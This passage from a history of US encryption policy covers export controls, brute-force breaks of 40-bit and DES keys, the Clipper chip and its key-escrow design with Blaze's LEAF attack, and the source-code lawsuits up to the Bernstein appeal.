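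Writing a second version with a longer key for American customers cost little. Companies spent much more on marketing, manufacturing and supporting it, especially if the program ran on 50 kinds of computer and needed two versions for each. The two versions also had to work together, and foreign customers could see that theirs was worse. Few Americans cared enough about security to make a separate version worthwhile, so companies often built one product that would pass export review and sold it everywhere. Lotus, whose Notes software depended on encryption, later negotiated its own compromise with the NSA.

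The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for their domestic effect as for their foreign one. The evidence for the domestic effect is strong because it comes from both the companies and the FBI. There is weaker evidence that the government intended it, although it helped the FBI, which had no law against strong encryption at home.

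### Breaking the permitted keys

Critics of the policy tried to show that the 40-bit keys permitted for export gave little protection. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, took up a public challenge to decrypt a mock order form that Netscape's software had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of the possibilities. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying them all would have taken 15 days.

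The next target was DES, the federal standard, which has a 56-bit key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, complained that officials were claiming it would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months to decrypt one DES message. The EFF and two partner companies built a machine to disprove this. It was an ordinary personal computer connected to boards of custom chips with more than 37,000 search units. Each unit tried keys and ran a quick check on the results. The computer then applied a stricter test to the few keys that passed. The project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000, most of it for research and design.

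In July 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) won a contest run by RSA Laboratories, finding a DES key in 56 hours by testing more than 88 billion keys a second. Tens of thousands of networked computers had set the previous record of 39 days. Six months later, according to the EFF's *Cracking DES*, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

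The published rate also shows how weak the export keys had become:

- **40 bits:** 2^40 ÷ 88,000,000,000 = 12.5 seconds to try every key, or about 6 seconds on average.
- **56 bits:** 2^56 ÷ 88,000,000,000 = 819,000 seconds, or 9.5 days, to try every key, and about 4.7 days on average.

*The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives an average of 4.5 days to find a DES key. That matches the slightly higher rate of 92 billion keys a second in *DES Key Search*, Rambus' description of the EFF's machine. The contest took only 56 hours because the EFF happened to find the key after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

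Specialists had known for years that such a machine was possible. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said the news was that someone could build it cheaply with standard technology. The earlier records had relied on help from thousands of strangers on the Internet. Diffie pointed out that a spy could not ask for such help with a stolen message without revealing the operation, but could run a machine like this in private. The EFF published the full design in a book but not online, because posting it might have been a crime under the export rules.

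### Counting foreign products

Critics also argued that foreigners who could not buy American encryption would buy someone else's. Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, kept a running survey and by March 1996 had counted 1,181 encryption products in the United States and abroad. By December 1997 it had found DES in 281 foreign and 466 American products. Kehl and colleagues cite a larger George Washington University study from June 1999, which found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were about as good as American ones.

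The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals that Trusted Information Systems had collected, and was less impressed. The company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. Some had obvious flaws. One British program accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The committee did not think specialized American products were any safer.

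A more serious limitation of the surveys was that they mostly counted specialized security products, which ordinary office workers seldom bought. Office workers used encryption if it came inside their e-mail or word-processing software, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The surveys were therefore good evidence that a determined foreign bank or army could get encryption without American help, but weak evidence that the controls had failed to keep it out of everyday foreign traffic, which was much of what the NSA wanted to read.

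Nobody knew how much business American companies were losing to export controls. Foreign customers who expected licensing trouble might not ask an American firm for a bid, and the firm might never learn of the lost sale. The committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the underlying data were too poor to justify much confidence in that range.

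### The National Research Council's recommendations

In 1996, a National Research Council study requested by Congress found that national encryption policy was not adequate for an information society, and that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Many opponents of export controls had expected the study to defend the controls. Former government officials filled much of the 16-member committee, and its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan. The committee recommended that companies be able to export DES products easily, but it did not call for an end to all controls. Tech Monitor reported that it wanted the permitted encryption strength to rise periodically as technology improved.

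Thirteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, because the secret details mattered to particular operations but not to the general argument. In 1980 the NSA had asked the Public Cryptography Study Group to accept the danger on faith. After 1996 it was much harder for officials to say that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets.

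### The move to the Commerce Department

The Clinton administration did not follow the committee's advice immediately. On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore announced a new policy, and on November 15 the President ordered the transfer of all but military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) explained in a memorandum that foreign and criminal use of encryption still justified controls, but that civilians now used it widely to protect their privacy and that the market was important to the economy.

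Companies had wanted encryption exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department for years, but the order withheld several of the usual benefits of that transfer. The Commerce Department did not have to approve an export just because foreign firms sold something similar. The Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports, which gave law enforcement a direct say. The accompanying memorandum (Clinton, 1996) also provided for encryption to return to the Munitions List if a new export statute left the controls too weak. The licensing staff moved from the State Department as well. The new rules took effect at the end of December.

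For two years, a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop a key-recovery system, which was essentially key escrow under a new name. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. The administration was offering immediate sales in exchange for design changes to future products that it had no legal authority to require.

Within two years, the administration gave up most of what it had sought from the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, last updated in January 2001, describes the changes. In May 1997 the Commerce Department agreed to approve products of any key length designed for financial transactions. In September 1998 the administration allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country after a single review, without requiring a promise of key recovery. It also allowed longer keys for insurers, health-care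 users, many online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

The 56-bit concession came two months after the EFF had publicly broken DES. By then it was much less useful to companies, because customers had come to expect 128 bits. The NSA also lost less than it might have seemed, since any large intelligence agency could afford a better machine than the EFF's.

### The liberalization of 2000

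The administration still hoped to preserve its controls by persuading other countries to adopt similar ones. In December 1998 it won agreement from the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that each member applies the common list at its own discretion, and none can veto another's exports. European governments soon had a reason to set their own policies. A report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that it was spying on their companies.

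In Congress, 258 members of the House, a majority, sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have ended most of the controls. Five committees approved versions of it in 1999, although the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees made theirs much more restrictive. Supporters did not have the votes to override a veto. In August an official advisory panel recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits. Lawsuits over the publication of source code were still pending. On September 16, before the full House could vote, the White House announced that it would change the rules itself. The change gave the industry most of what it wanted but left future administrations free to change the rules again without asking Congress.

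The Commerce Department issued the new regulations on January 14, 2000. They replaced limits on key length with distinctions between products and customers:

1. A company could export retail products with keys of any length, to any customer outside seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. It first had to submit the product for one technical review, and it could ship after 30 days if it heard nothing.
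2. It could sell other encryption products to foreign businesses and individuals after a review, but generally needed a license to sell them to foreign governments.
3. A programmer could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the department.

The Clinton administration also stopped requiring American firms to obtain export licenses under the "deemed export" rule for foreign nationals who worked on encryption in the United States. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners. The administration responded in July with similar terms for exports to 23 countries, including sales to their governments, and generally dropped the 30-day waiting period.

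Several controls remained after 2000:

- The ban on exports to the seven listed countries.
- Technical reviews before export, and reports afterward on many sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits.
- Licenses for selling non-retail products to governments outside the favored countries.
- State Department control of encryption designed for military use.

Products for protecting communications infrastructure did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau identify national communications systems as the main target of American eavesdropping, so the government had kept some control over the exports that mattered most to the NSA. They credit the Internet and open-source software with much of the change in policy, while Kehl and colleagues put more weight on organized campaigning.

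### What the controls achieved

The government's best defense of the policy is that it delayed the loss of intelligence. The National Research Council described the controls as a way to slow the spread of strong encryption and to let officials monitor and influence the products that companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more foreign traffic in the long run. By that standard, the spread of strong encryption after 2000 does not prove that the policy failed, because each year of delay let the NSA read messages it would otherwise have lost.

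The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, the rules clearly limited their exports, and very few foreign companies had stepped in with products as easy to use. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, wrote that the policy had succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. The main weakness of this defense is that Americans did not use much encryption either, so some of the delay came from a general lack of interest in security. The committee thought both causes were probably at work. The major powers designed their own ciphers and were largely unaffected. Since the value of the intelligence gained from the delay remains secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

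Some of the harm from the export controls appeared much later. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they named FREAK, which affected Apple and Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. An attacker could force a vulnerable browser to use a 512-bit RSA key, the maximum that the 1992 bargain had allowed for exchanging keys. By 2015 a computer could break such a key within hours, and the attacker could then steal passwords and other personal data. Two months later, researchers found a similar flaw, Logjam, which also let an attacker downgrade a secure connection to export-grade keys. Most engineers had stopped using these keys after the government relaxed the rules, but the code that accepted them had stayed in some browsers and servers, largely unnoticed, for about 15 years.

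## The Clipper chip and key escrow, 1993 to 1996

Export controls weakened much of the encryption that Americans used, but they could not stop a company from selling strong encryption within the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced such a product, the Telephone Security Device 3600, a small box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. It digitized speech and encrypted it with DES, so a police wiretap on a call between two of these boxes would record only scrambled data.

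The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal computer standards, later told the Senate that the NSA had been developing key escrow for about five years to meet the needs of law enforcement. The chip that implemented key escrow became known as Clipper.

### AT&T's change of design

In November 1992 Attorney General William Barr recused himself and left FBI Director William Sessions to deal with AT&T. The next month J. R. Davis, an FBI official, urged Sessions to make a last effort to win over President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. Davis wanted permission to ask AT&T to use Clipper in its next production run. In his memorandum, the FBI's *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II* (1992), he worried that news of an "exploitable" chip might come out during the change of presidents, and that the Clinton administration might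 then disown the plan to avoid controversy.

The new administration adopted it instead. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a briefing for the National Security Council, discussed buying 9,000 of the AT&T devices at about $1,000 each, roughly half what the FBI paid for comparable secure telephones. The main funding source under consideration for the $9 million was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

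On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip. The same day, AT&T (1993) said it would put the chip in all its secure telephones except those for classified government work, and called itself the "first company to publicly commit" to the technology. AT&T recalled its models that used DES encryption. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, learned of Clipper from *The New York Times*. Blaze (2011) wrote in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on Clipper.

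AT&T had commercial reasons to agree. The unit that designed the device also made the government's STU-III secure telephone, so the government was already an important customer, and it was offering to buy most of the first batch. The released documents contain no threat against the company, although censors blacked out many paragraphs.

### What happened during a call

Clipper encrypted speech with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, which gave an attacker about 16.8 million times as many keys to try. The government let a small panel of outside experts, led by the Georgetown computer scientist Dorothy Denning, examine the cipher. Kehl and colleagues report that the panel found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a shortcut. The panel estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking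 DES did in 1993, a figure that follows from the 24 extra bits if computing costs halve every 18 months.

Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent secret key, the unit key. It also held a family key, which all compatible chips shared. A secure call began as follows:

1. The two devices used a public-key method to agree on a session key, a fresh 80-bit key for that call alone. Both displayed a short code, which the callers could read to each other to check that nobody was sitting between them.
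2. Each chip produced a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained an encrypted copy of the session key.
3. The devices exchanged these fields. If a LEAF failed a built-in test, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything.
4. The chips then encrypted and decrypted the conversation with Skipjack.

The LEAF had three parts, and the chip encrypted all of them together with the family key:

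| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Told the government which chip had sent the LEAF |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Let the government recover the conversation |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip test whether the LEAF was valid |

To listen to an encrypted call, police first needed the same legal authority as for any other wiretap, normally a court order. They recorded the call and used the family key to decrypt the LEAF and read the serial number. They took this number and proof of their authority to two escrow agencies, each of which held one 80-bit component of the unit key. Combining the components bit by bit produced the unit key, so neither agency could produce it alone. The unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call.

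The split protected the keys only until the agencies released them. Once investigators had a unit key, they could in principle decrypt any call the device had made or would make. When a commenter raised this problem, NIST answered that administrative procedures would control how released keys were used, and that later chips might include technical limits. Sessions had also warned that anyone who stole the full list of keys could gain access to every Clipper device.

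The White House promised in 1993 that two "independent entities" would hold the keys. In February 1994 the Justice Department chose NIST, which was issuing the standard, and a division of the Treasury Department. Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI.

### A voluntary standard

The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), a presidential directive with an accompanying statement, told the Attorney General to "request" that manufacturers install the Clipper chip. Any company could refuse, and Americans could keep using whatever encryption they liked. The administration hoped to make Clipper common without requiring it.

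The government encouraged the adoption of Clipper partly through its own purchases, beginning with several thousand AT&T devices. On February 4, 1994, the Commerce Department also approved a federal standard for escrowed encryption. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explains that without the new standard, agencies would have needed a formal waiver from the DES standard to buy escrowed devices. Agencies were not required to buy them. Export rules gave companies a further incentive. On the day of the approval, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) promised procedures for exporting Clipper products to most countries, while strict controls remained on other strong encryption.

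Many people doubted that the scheme would remain voluntary, and some officials had privately concluded that it could not. Two months before the announcement, a working group from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department studied encryption more broadly. Sessions (1993, *Encryption*) sent the group's paper to the National Security Council. The group thought technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that this required "legislation mandating the use of Government approved encryption products" or a similar rule.

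The White House did not adopt this recommendation. In April 1993 it left the question of legal restrictions to a policy review and declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption. In February 1994 it said it had no intention of restricting domestic encryption. The public's suspicion was therefore reasonable, even though the administration never ordered anyone to use Clipper.

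### The case for Clipper

The administration argued that encryption would otherwise shield terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals from lawful surveillance. Drug cases accounted for 76 percent of court-approved wiretaps in 1994, according to *Big Brother Calling*, a *Wired* review of the AT&T device. Police had so far rarely encountered encryption because it was expensive and awkward to use. The FBI expected this to change as people moved to cordless and cellular telephones, which were easy to eavesdrop on, and as e-mail replaced some calls. Clipper would give law-abiding customers better protection than DES and let police keep the access they already had.

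Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held. NIST replied that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable. The administration's unstated hope was presumably that criminals would keep using whatever came with their telephones. This could work only if nearly every telephone used escrow, which the working group thought would require a law. A voluntary program was easier to defend politically, but it left criminals free to buy devices without escrow.

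The FBI's forecast proved too pessimistic for at least the next 17 years. Blaze cited the federal wiretap report for 2010, when police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 taps and got the evidence they wanted in all six. Blaze said this was because investigators can often get the unencrypted message, or the key, from a computer at one end of the conversation. The figures leave out any taps that police did not seek because they expected encryption, and they predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps.

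### Public opposition

NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard in July 1993 and received 320:

- **Government organizations:** 22
- **Industry organizations:** 22
- **Individuals:** 276

Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, and Kehl and colleagues count only two favorable comments in total. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, about three-quarters of those from outside government. Many of these repeated its arguments, so the total is better evidence of an organized campaign than of general opinion. But the 22 industry organizations that commented included several large computer companies, and even federal agencies complained that they had not seen the details of how escrow would work.

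Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step toward banning other encryption. Others objected to government custody of the keys or to the secret algorithm, Skipjack. NIST said secrecy was essential because anyone who knew how Skipjack worked could build a device that used it without escrow. It also disclosed an estimate that the chip's physical defenses would hold for one to four years against a specialized laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million.

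The comments changed some technical details but not the decision. In one change, NIST required both directions of a call to use the same session key, so that police with an order against one party could hear the whole conversation. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, acknowledged that the "vast majority of comments were negative" but said many came from people who misunderstood or disbelieved the promise that the standard would be voluntary.

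Opposition continued to grow. In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy advocates, including Diffie, Hellman and Rivest, urged the White House to drop the plan. An electronic petition gathered over 50,000 signatures, a very large number for the Internet then. In a CNN/*Time* poll that March, 80 percent of Americans opposed Clipper, though the plan was technical and answers probably depended a good deal on the question's wording. The Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists, planned boycotts of AT&T.

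Historians disagree about where industry stood on Clipper. Foley (2019) writes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that academics opposed the chip while industry leaders supported it and agreed to make or sell compatible products. That account fits AT&T's equipment business and the chip's suppliers better than it fits the computer industry. In May 1993 a trade association of 26 large computer companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, criticized the plan's economics. AT&T belonged to that association and to a coalition that wrote to President Clinton the same month with concerns about Clipper, so its decision to sell the chip did not commit the whole company to the policy.

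### Blaze's attack on the LEAF

The NSA gave Blaze the means to find Clipper's best-known flaw. Its staff came to Bell Laboratories to explain the system, and Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a factual summary online with the agency's permission. A week later the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of a plug-in card for encrypting e-mail and computer files. The card's chip was more advanced than Clipper but used the same kind of LEAF. The NSA agreed that he could publish what he learned.

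Blaze asked how one chip could force another to send a valid LEAF, while most critics were asking whether the government would abuse the keys or whether Skipjack was secure. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check that the LEAF contained the correct session key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which depended on the session key and other data from that exchange.

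A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. A random string of 128 bits therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the test. The sender did not need to know the secret family key to find such a string, because the sender's own card would test as many as it was given. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, described the attack:

1. Agree on a session key with the other person in the normal way.
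2. Generate a random 128-bit string and give it to the card as if it were a LEAF.
3. Repeat until the card accepts one, which takes 65,536 attempts on average.
4. Send that string in place of the real LEAF, along with the encrypted message.

The recipient's chip would accept the forged LEAF and decrypt the message as usual, so the recipient did not have to cooperate or even know about it. A wiretapper who opened it would find a correct checksum, but the serial number and session key would be random bits that the escrow agencies could not use.

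Each attempt took Blaze's equipment 38 milliseconds, so the average search of 65,536 attempts took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working at once would take less than 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-storage program that ran the search in the background, so the delay hardly mattered. Two users who were both willing to cheat had an easier method. The receiver's card could generate and accept its own LEAF, so the sender never had to transmit one.

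A user who sent a false LEAF got strong encryption without government access, which arguably made the user safer. The attack did not break Skipjack or let anyone read another person's messages. It worked poorly on telephones because each call had a new session key, so a caller could not prepare a forgery in advance, and few people would wait 42 minutes for a connection. In practice, the AT&T device, the only Clipper product on sale to the public, remained open to wiretaps.

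Blaze suggested lengthening the checksum from 16 to 32 bits, which would raise the average search on one card from 42 minutes to about five years. The designers could make room for the extra 16 bits by leaving out part of the encrypted session key. A wiretapper could recover the missing part by trial in a few seconds. He thought other remedies would cause trouble. For example, if a chip shut down after too many false LEAFs, an enemy could disable it by sending bad data.

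Someone passed his draft to a reporter, and *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (Markoff, 1994) ran on the front page of *The New York Times* on June 2. Executives elsewhere in AT&T could not understand why a company researcher would publish such a finding, but Bell Laboratories managers defended him. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and was still the only technology of its kind. This was a fair answer for telephones but a much weaker one for e-mail and stored files, where the government planned to use the cards next.

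Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thought his paper might have hastened Clipper's end but that the plan would have failed anyway, and sales of the AT&T device support his view.

### Why government purchases did not create a market

The government was the only major customer for AT&T's device, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's note on a photograph of the hardware. AT&T eventually sold the division that made the device. NIST formally withdrew the standard in October 2015, long after it had become obsolete.

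Private buyers had little reason to follow the government's lead. An encrypted call needs a device at each end. Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, gave the price as $1,300 each, or $2,600 for a pair that could call only each other and other compatible units. The chip was a small part of this, at $26 with its keys installed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. But even $26 was expensive compared with software, which a computer company could write once and copy for almost nothing. Clipper could not be implemented in software, because users would have altered the program to remove the escrow feature. In August 1993, before the standard was approved, NIST invited software companies to help solve this problem.

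Government purchases had helped DES because banks and other businesses also wanted a trusted cipher. Private customers wanted Clipper's stronger encryption, but the escrow feature was useful only to the police, and American businesses could legally buy DES or RSA products without it. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a secret American cipher when the US government held the keys, which reduced the value of the promised export licenses.

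The $9 million order was also small. It could matter to one AT&T business unit but not to the makers of computers and software, whose customers were mostly private. The administration did not make full use of its own buying power. Federal agencies could keep their DES equipment, and one told NIST that it opposed the standard because replacing or modifying its equipment would be a burden. NIST expected agencies to adopt Clipper gradually as old devices wore out.

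The plan had one success, an agreement with AT&T that took an unescrowed telephone encryption device off the market before criminals or others could buy many of them. This worked because one company made the device and depended on government business. The government could not make the same agreement with every company that wrote encryption software.

### Commercial key escrow

The administration began looking for a replacement even as it approved the Clipper standard. Its February 1994 statement promised to work with industry on escrow software and other alternatives to the chip. The result, which officials called commercial key escrow, changed several of the features that companies had disliked:

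| | Clipper | Commercial key escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Chip from an approved supplier | Software or hardware of the company's own design |
| Cipher | Secret NSA algorithm | Company's choice |
| Key length | 80 bits | Up to 64 bits in the 1995 proposal |
| Key holders | Two federal agencies | Private agents certified by the government |

The administration offered easier exports to companies that accepted these terms, and renewed the offer in its key-recovery bargain of late 1996. The 64-bit key limit makes more sense as protection for the NSA than as a law-enforcement measure. Police with an escrowed key do not need to search for it, but the NSA could not ask an American escrow agent for help without a suitable legal order and might want to break a foreign user's key by brute force.

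Businesses saw some value in storing spare keys, because a company can lose access to its own files when an employee loses a key. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that companies wanted the market to decide how spare-key products developed and objected to any government role in choosing who held the keys. A company also has little use for a spare key to a telephone call, because the callers can simply talk again. The police needed access to calls as well as files, without the user's knowledge.

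Critics called the revised plans "Clipper II" and "Clipper III". In May 1996 Senator Conrad Burns called Clipper III "a swing and a miss" and introduced a bill that would have prohibited mandatory escrow. That same month, the National Research Council recommended in its study that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. Moving escrow into software did not remove the technical problems. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung found attacks on Clipper and on newer designs, including one from Trusted Information Systems.

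The administration needed foreign governments to adopt similar rules, because customers could otherwise buy products abroad that had no escrow. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow. The European Commission rejected the American approach later that year, arguing that it would weaken privacy and commerce and would probably not work.

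In 1997, a group that included Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and Schneier examined law enforcement's requirements for key recovery systems, regardless of what the systems were called. They concluded that key recovery made encryption less secure, more costly and harder to use, and that building it on the scale the government wanted was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Their objection applied even to a system without flaws like the one Blaze had found, which a longer checksum could have fixed. Someone would still have to guard a growing store of other people's keys and release the right ones quickly to thousands of police agencies.

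## Phil Zimmermann and the lawsuits over source code, 1993 to 2003

Key escrow depended on companies that the government could ask, pay or license. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, gave his encryption program away and had no export license to lose, so officials put him under criminal investigation instead. During the 1990s three other people sued over the same export rules. They argued that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech, and that the government cannot require a license to publish it.

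### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

A 1991 Senate bill included a clause stating that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. Zimmermann hurried to finish his program, PGP, before such a rule could pass. That June he gave copies to friends, and one of them posted it on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. People abroad had it within days. The clause never became law.

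The Customs Service began investigating in early 1993. Its theory was that PGP was a munition and that putting it on a network open to foreigners amounted to exporting it without a license. At the time, a willful violation carried up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. In September 1993 a federal grand jury in California subpoenaed records from two software companies, including ViaCrypt, which had the right to sell a commercial version of PGP.

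The case against Zimmermann had weak points. He had not posted the program himself, and prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew he was breaking the law. No court had decided whether posting a file on an American computer was an export. On January 11, 1996, after nearly three years, the prosecutors announced without giving a reason that they would not charge him. The five-year limit for bringing charges over the 1991 posting would have expired that June.

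While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and compile a working copy of the program. To stop this, the government would have had to ban the export of a book, and it did not try. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and released an international edition. By then the export rules exempted printed code, although the government had reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

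An investigation can impose much of the burden of a prosecution without leading to a court ruling. Zimmermann needed defense lawyers for three years and relied on donations from supporters to help pay for them. Because he never stood trial, no court ruled on the government's theory, and other programmers still had to guess whether posting their work was a crime. Daniel Bernstein, one of the three people who sued, submitted statements to the courts from Zimmermann and other people affected by the same rules. The State Department had found that one of the others violated the rules by posting an encryption program. Another, the law professor Peter Junger, said he had censored his own work for fear of the regulations.

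These statements are good evidence that the export rules suppressed some publication, but they do not show how much the investigation of Zimmermann added to that effect. The investigation failed to contain PGP, which had already spread beyond the government's control when Customs opened the case, and the publicity attracted new users. Prosecutors may have wanted to frighten others, or they may have concluded that they would lose.

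### Karn: a book and a disk

Judges almost never reviewed export decisions, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained, so exporters who wanted a hearing had to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right.

To test the export rules, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department in early 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a munition, noting that it stored each program in a separate file, which a user could easily compile. A foreign reader could make the same files by typing in the code from the book.

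Karn lost two appeals inside the department and sued in 1995. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled for the government. He held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the Munitions List. On the constitutional claim, he assumed without deciding that the code was speech but upheld the rule because it targeted what the code could do in a computer rather than the ideas it expressed. He accepted that the restriction served an important interest and would not second-guess the executive branch's judgment about the danger to intelligence gathering.

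Treating the book and the disk differently looked absurd to Karn's supporters, but it helped the government. Officials could argue that they were not trying to suppress ideas about cryptography, since they let anyone export the same ideas on paper. Scanners weakened the practical case for the distinction but did not affect this legal argument.

In January 1997 the appeals court sent Karn's case back to the trial court to consider the Commerce Department's new rules, without deciding whether the code was speech. The dispute ended after the government relaxed export controls in 2000, and the appeals court never ruled on the constitutional questions.

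### Bernstein: a license to publish

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle, which used a one-way hash function. Such a function turns any input into a short output of fixed length, and recovering the input from the output is infeasible. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this made no sense, because a programmer could easily build a cipher around any publicly available hash function. Snuffle showed how to do this, so it made a political point as well as a scientific one.

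Daniel Bernstein described his encryption method in an academic paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later wrote instructions in English that followed the code almost line by line. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish these, it told him he needed a license for all of them, including the paper. He sued in 1995. That June the department said it had never meant to restrict the paper, but it still required a license for the code and instructions.

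Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times:

- **April 1996:** She held that source code is speech under the First Amendment.
- **December 1996:** She struck down the State Department's license requirement as a prior restraint.
- **August 1997:** She struck down the Commerce Department's replacement for the same reason.

Her last ruling barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended the order two weeks later so the government could appeal.

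The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In May 1999 a three-judge panel upheld her ruling two to one. In the majority opinion, Judge Betty Fletcher first considered whether source code was expression. Cryptographers had testified that they used it to state their methods precisely and to let colleagues test them, and the government had offered no contrary evidence. Fletcher compared their use of code to the way "mathematicians use equations or economists use graphs."

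The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly, without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that programmers write source code partly for human readers, since a computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the machine's own language. She also rejected the idea that "even one drop" of functionality could remove constitutional protection. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

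The panel then considered the license itself. Officials could refuse one whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no more specific standard. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court had set three conditions for a system that requires permission to speak:

1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
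2. The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a judge.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove the case for doing so.

The export rules failed the first two, so the panel did not need to apply the third. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision. Justice Department lawyers had reached much the same view in 1978.

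The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, accepted that Bernstein used code to communicate, but thought this was unusual because most people wanted encryption code to keep messages secret and very few could read it. He therefore saw exporting code as conduct, like exporting a tool, and pointed to the exemption for printed code as evidence that the rules did not target ideas. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

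The majority kept its ruling narrow. It said that much software is not expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code. It also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing encryption code would directly and immediately endanger the nation, one of the few grounds on which courts might allow a prior restraint.

### How the Bernstein case ended

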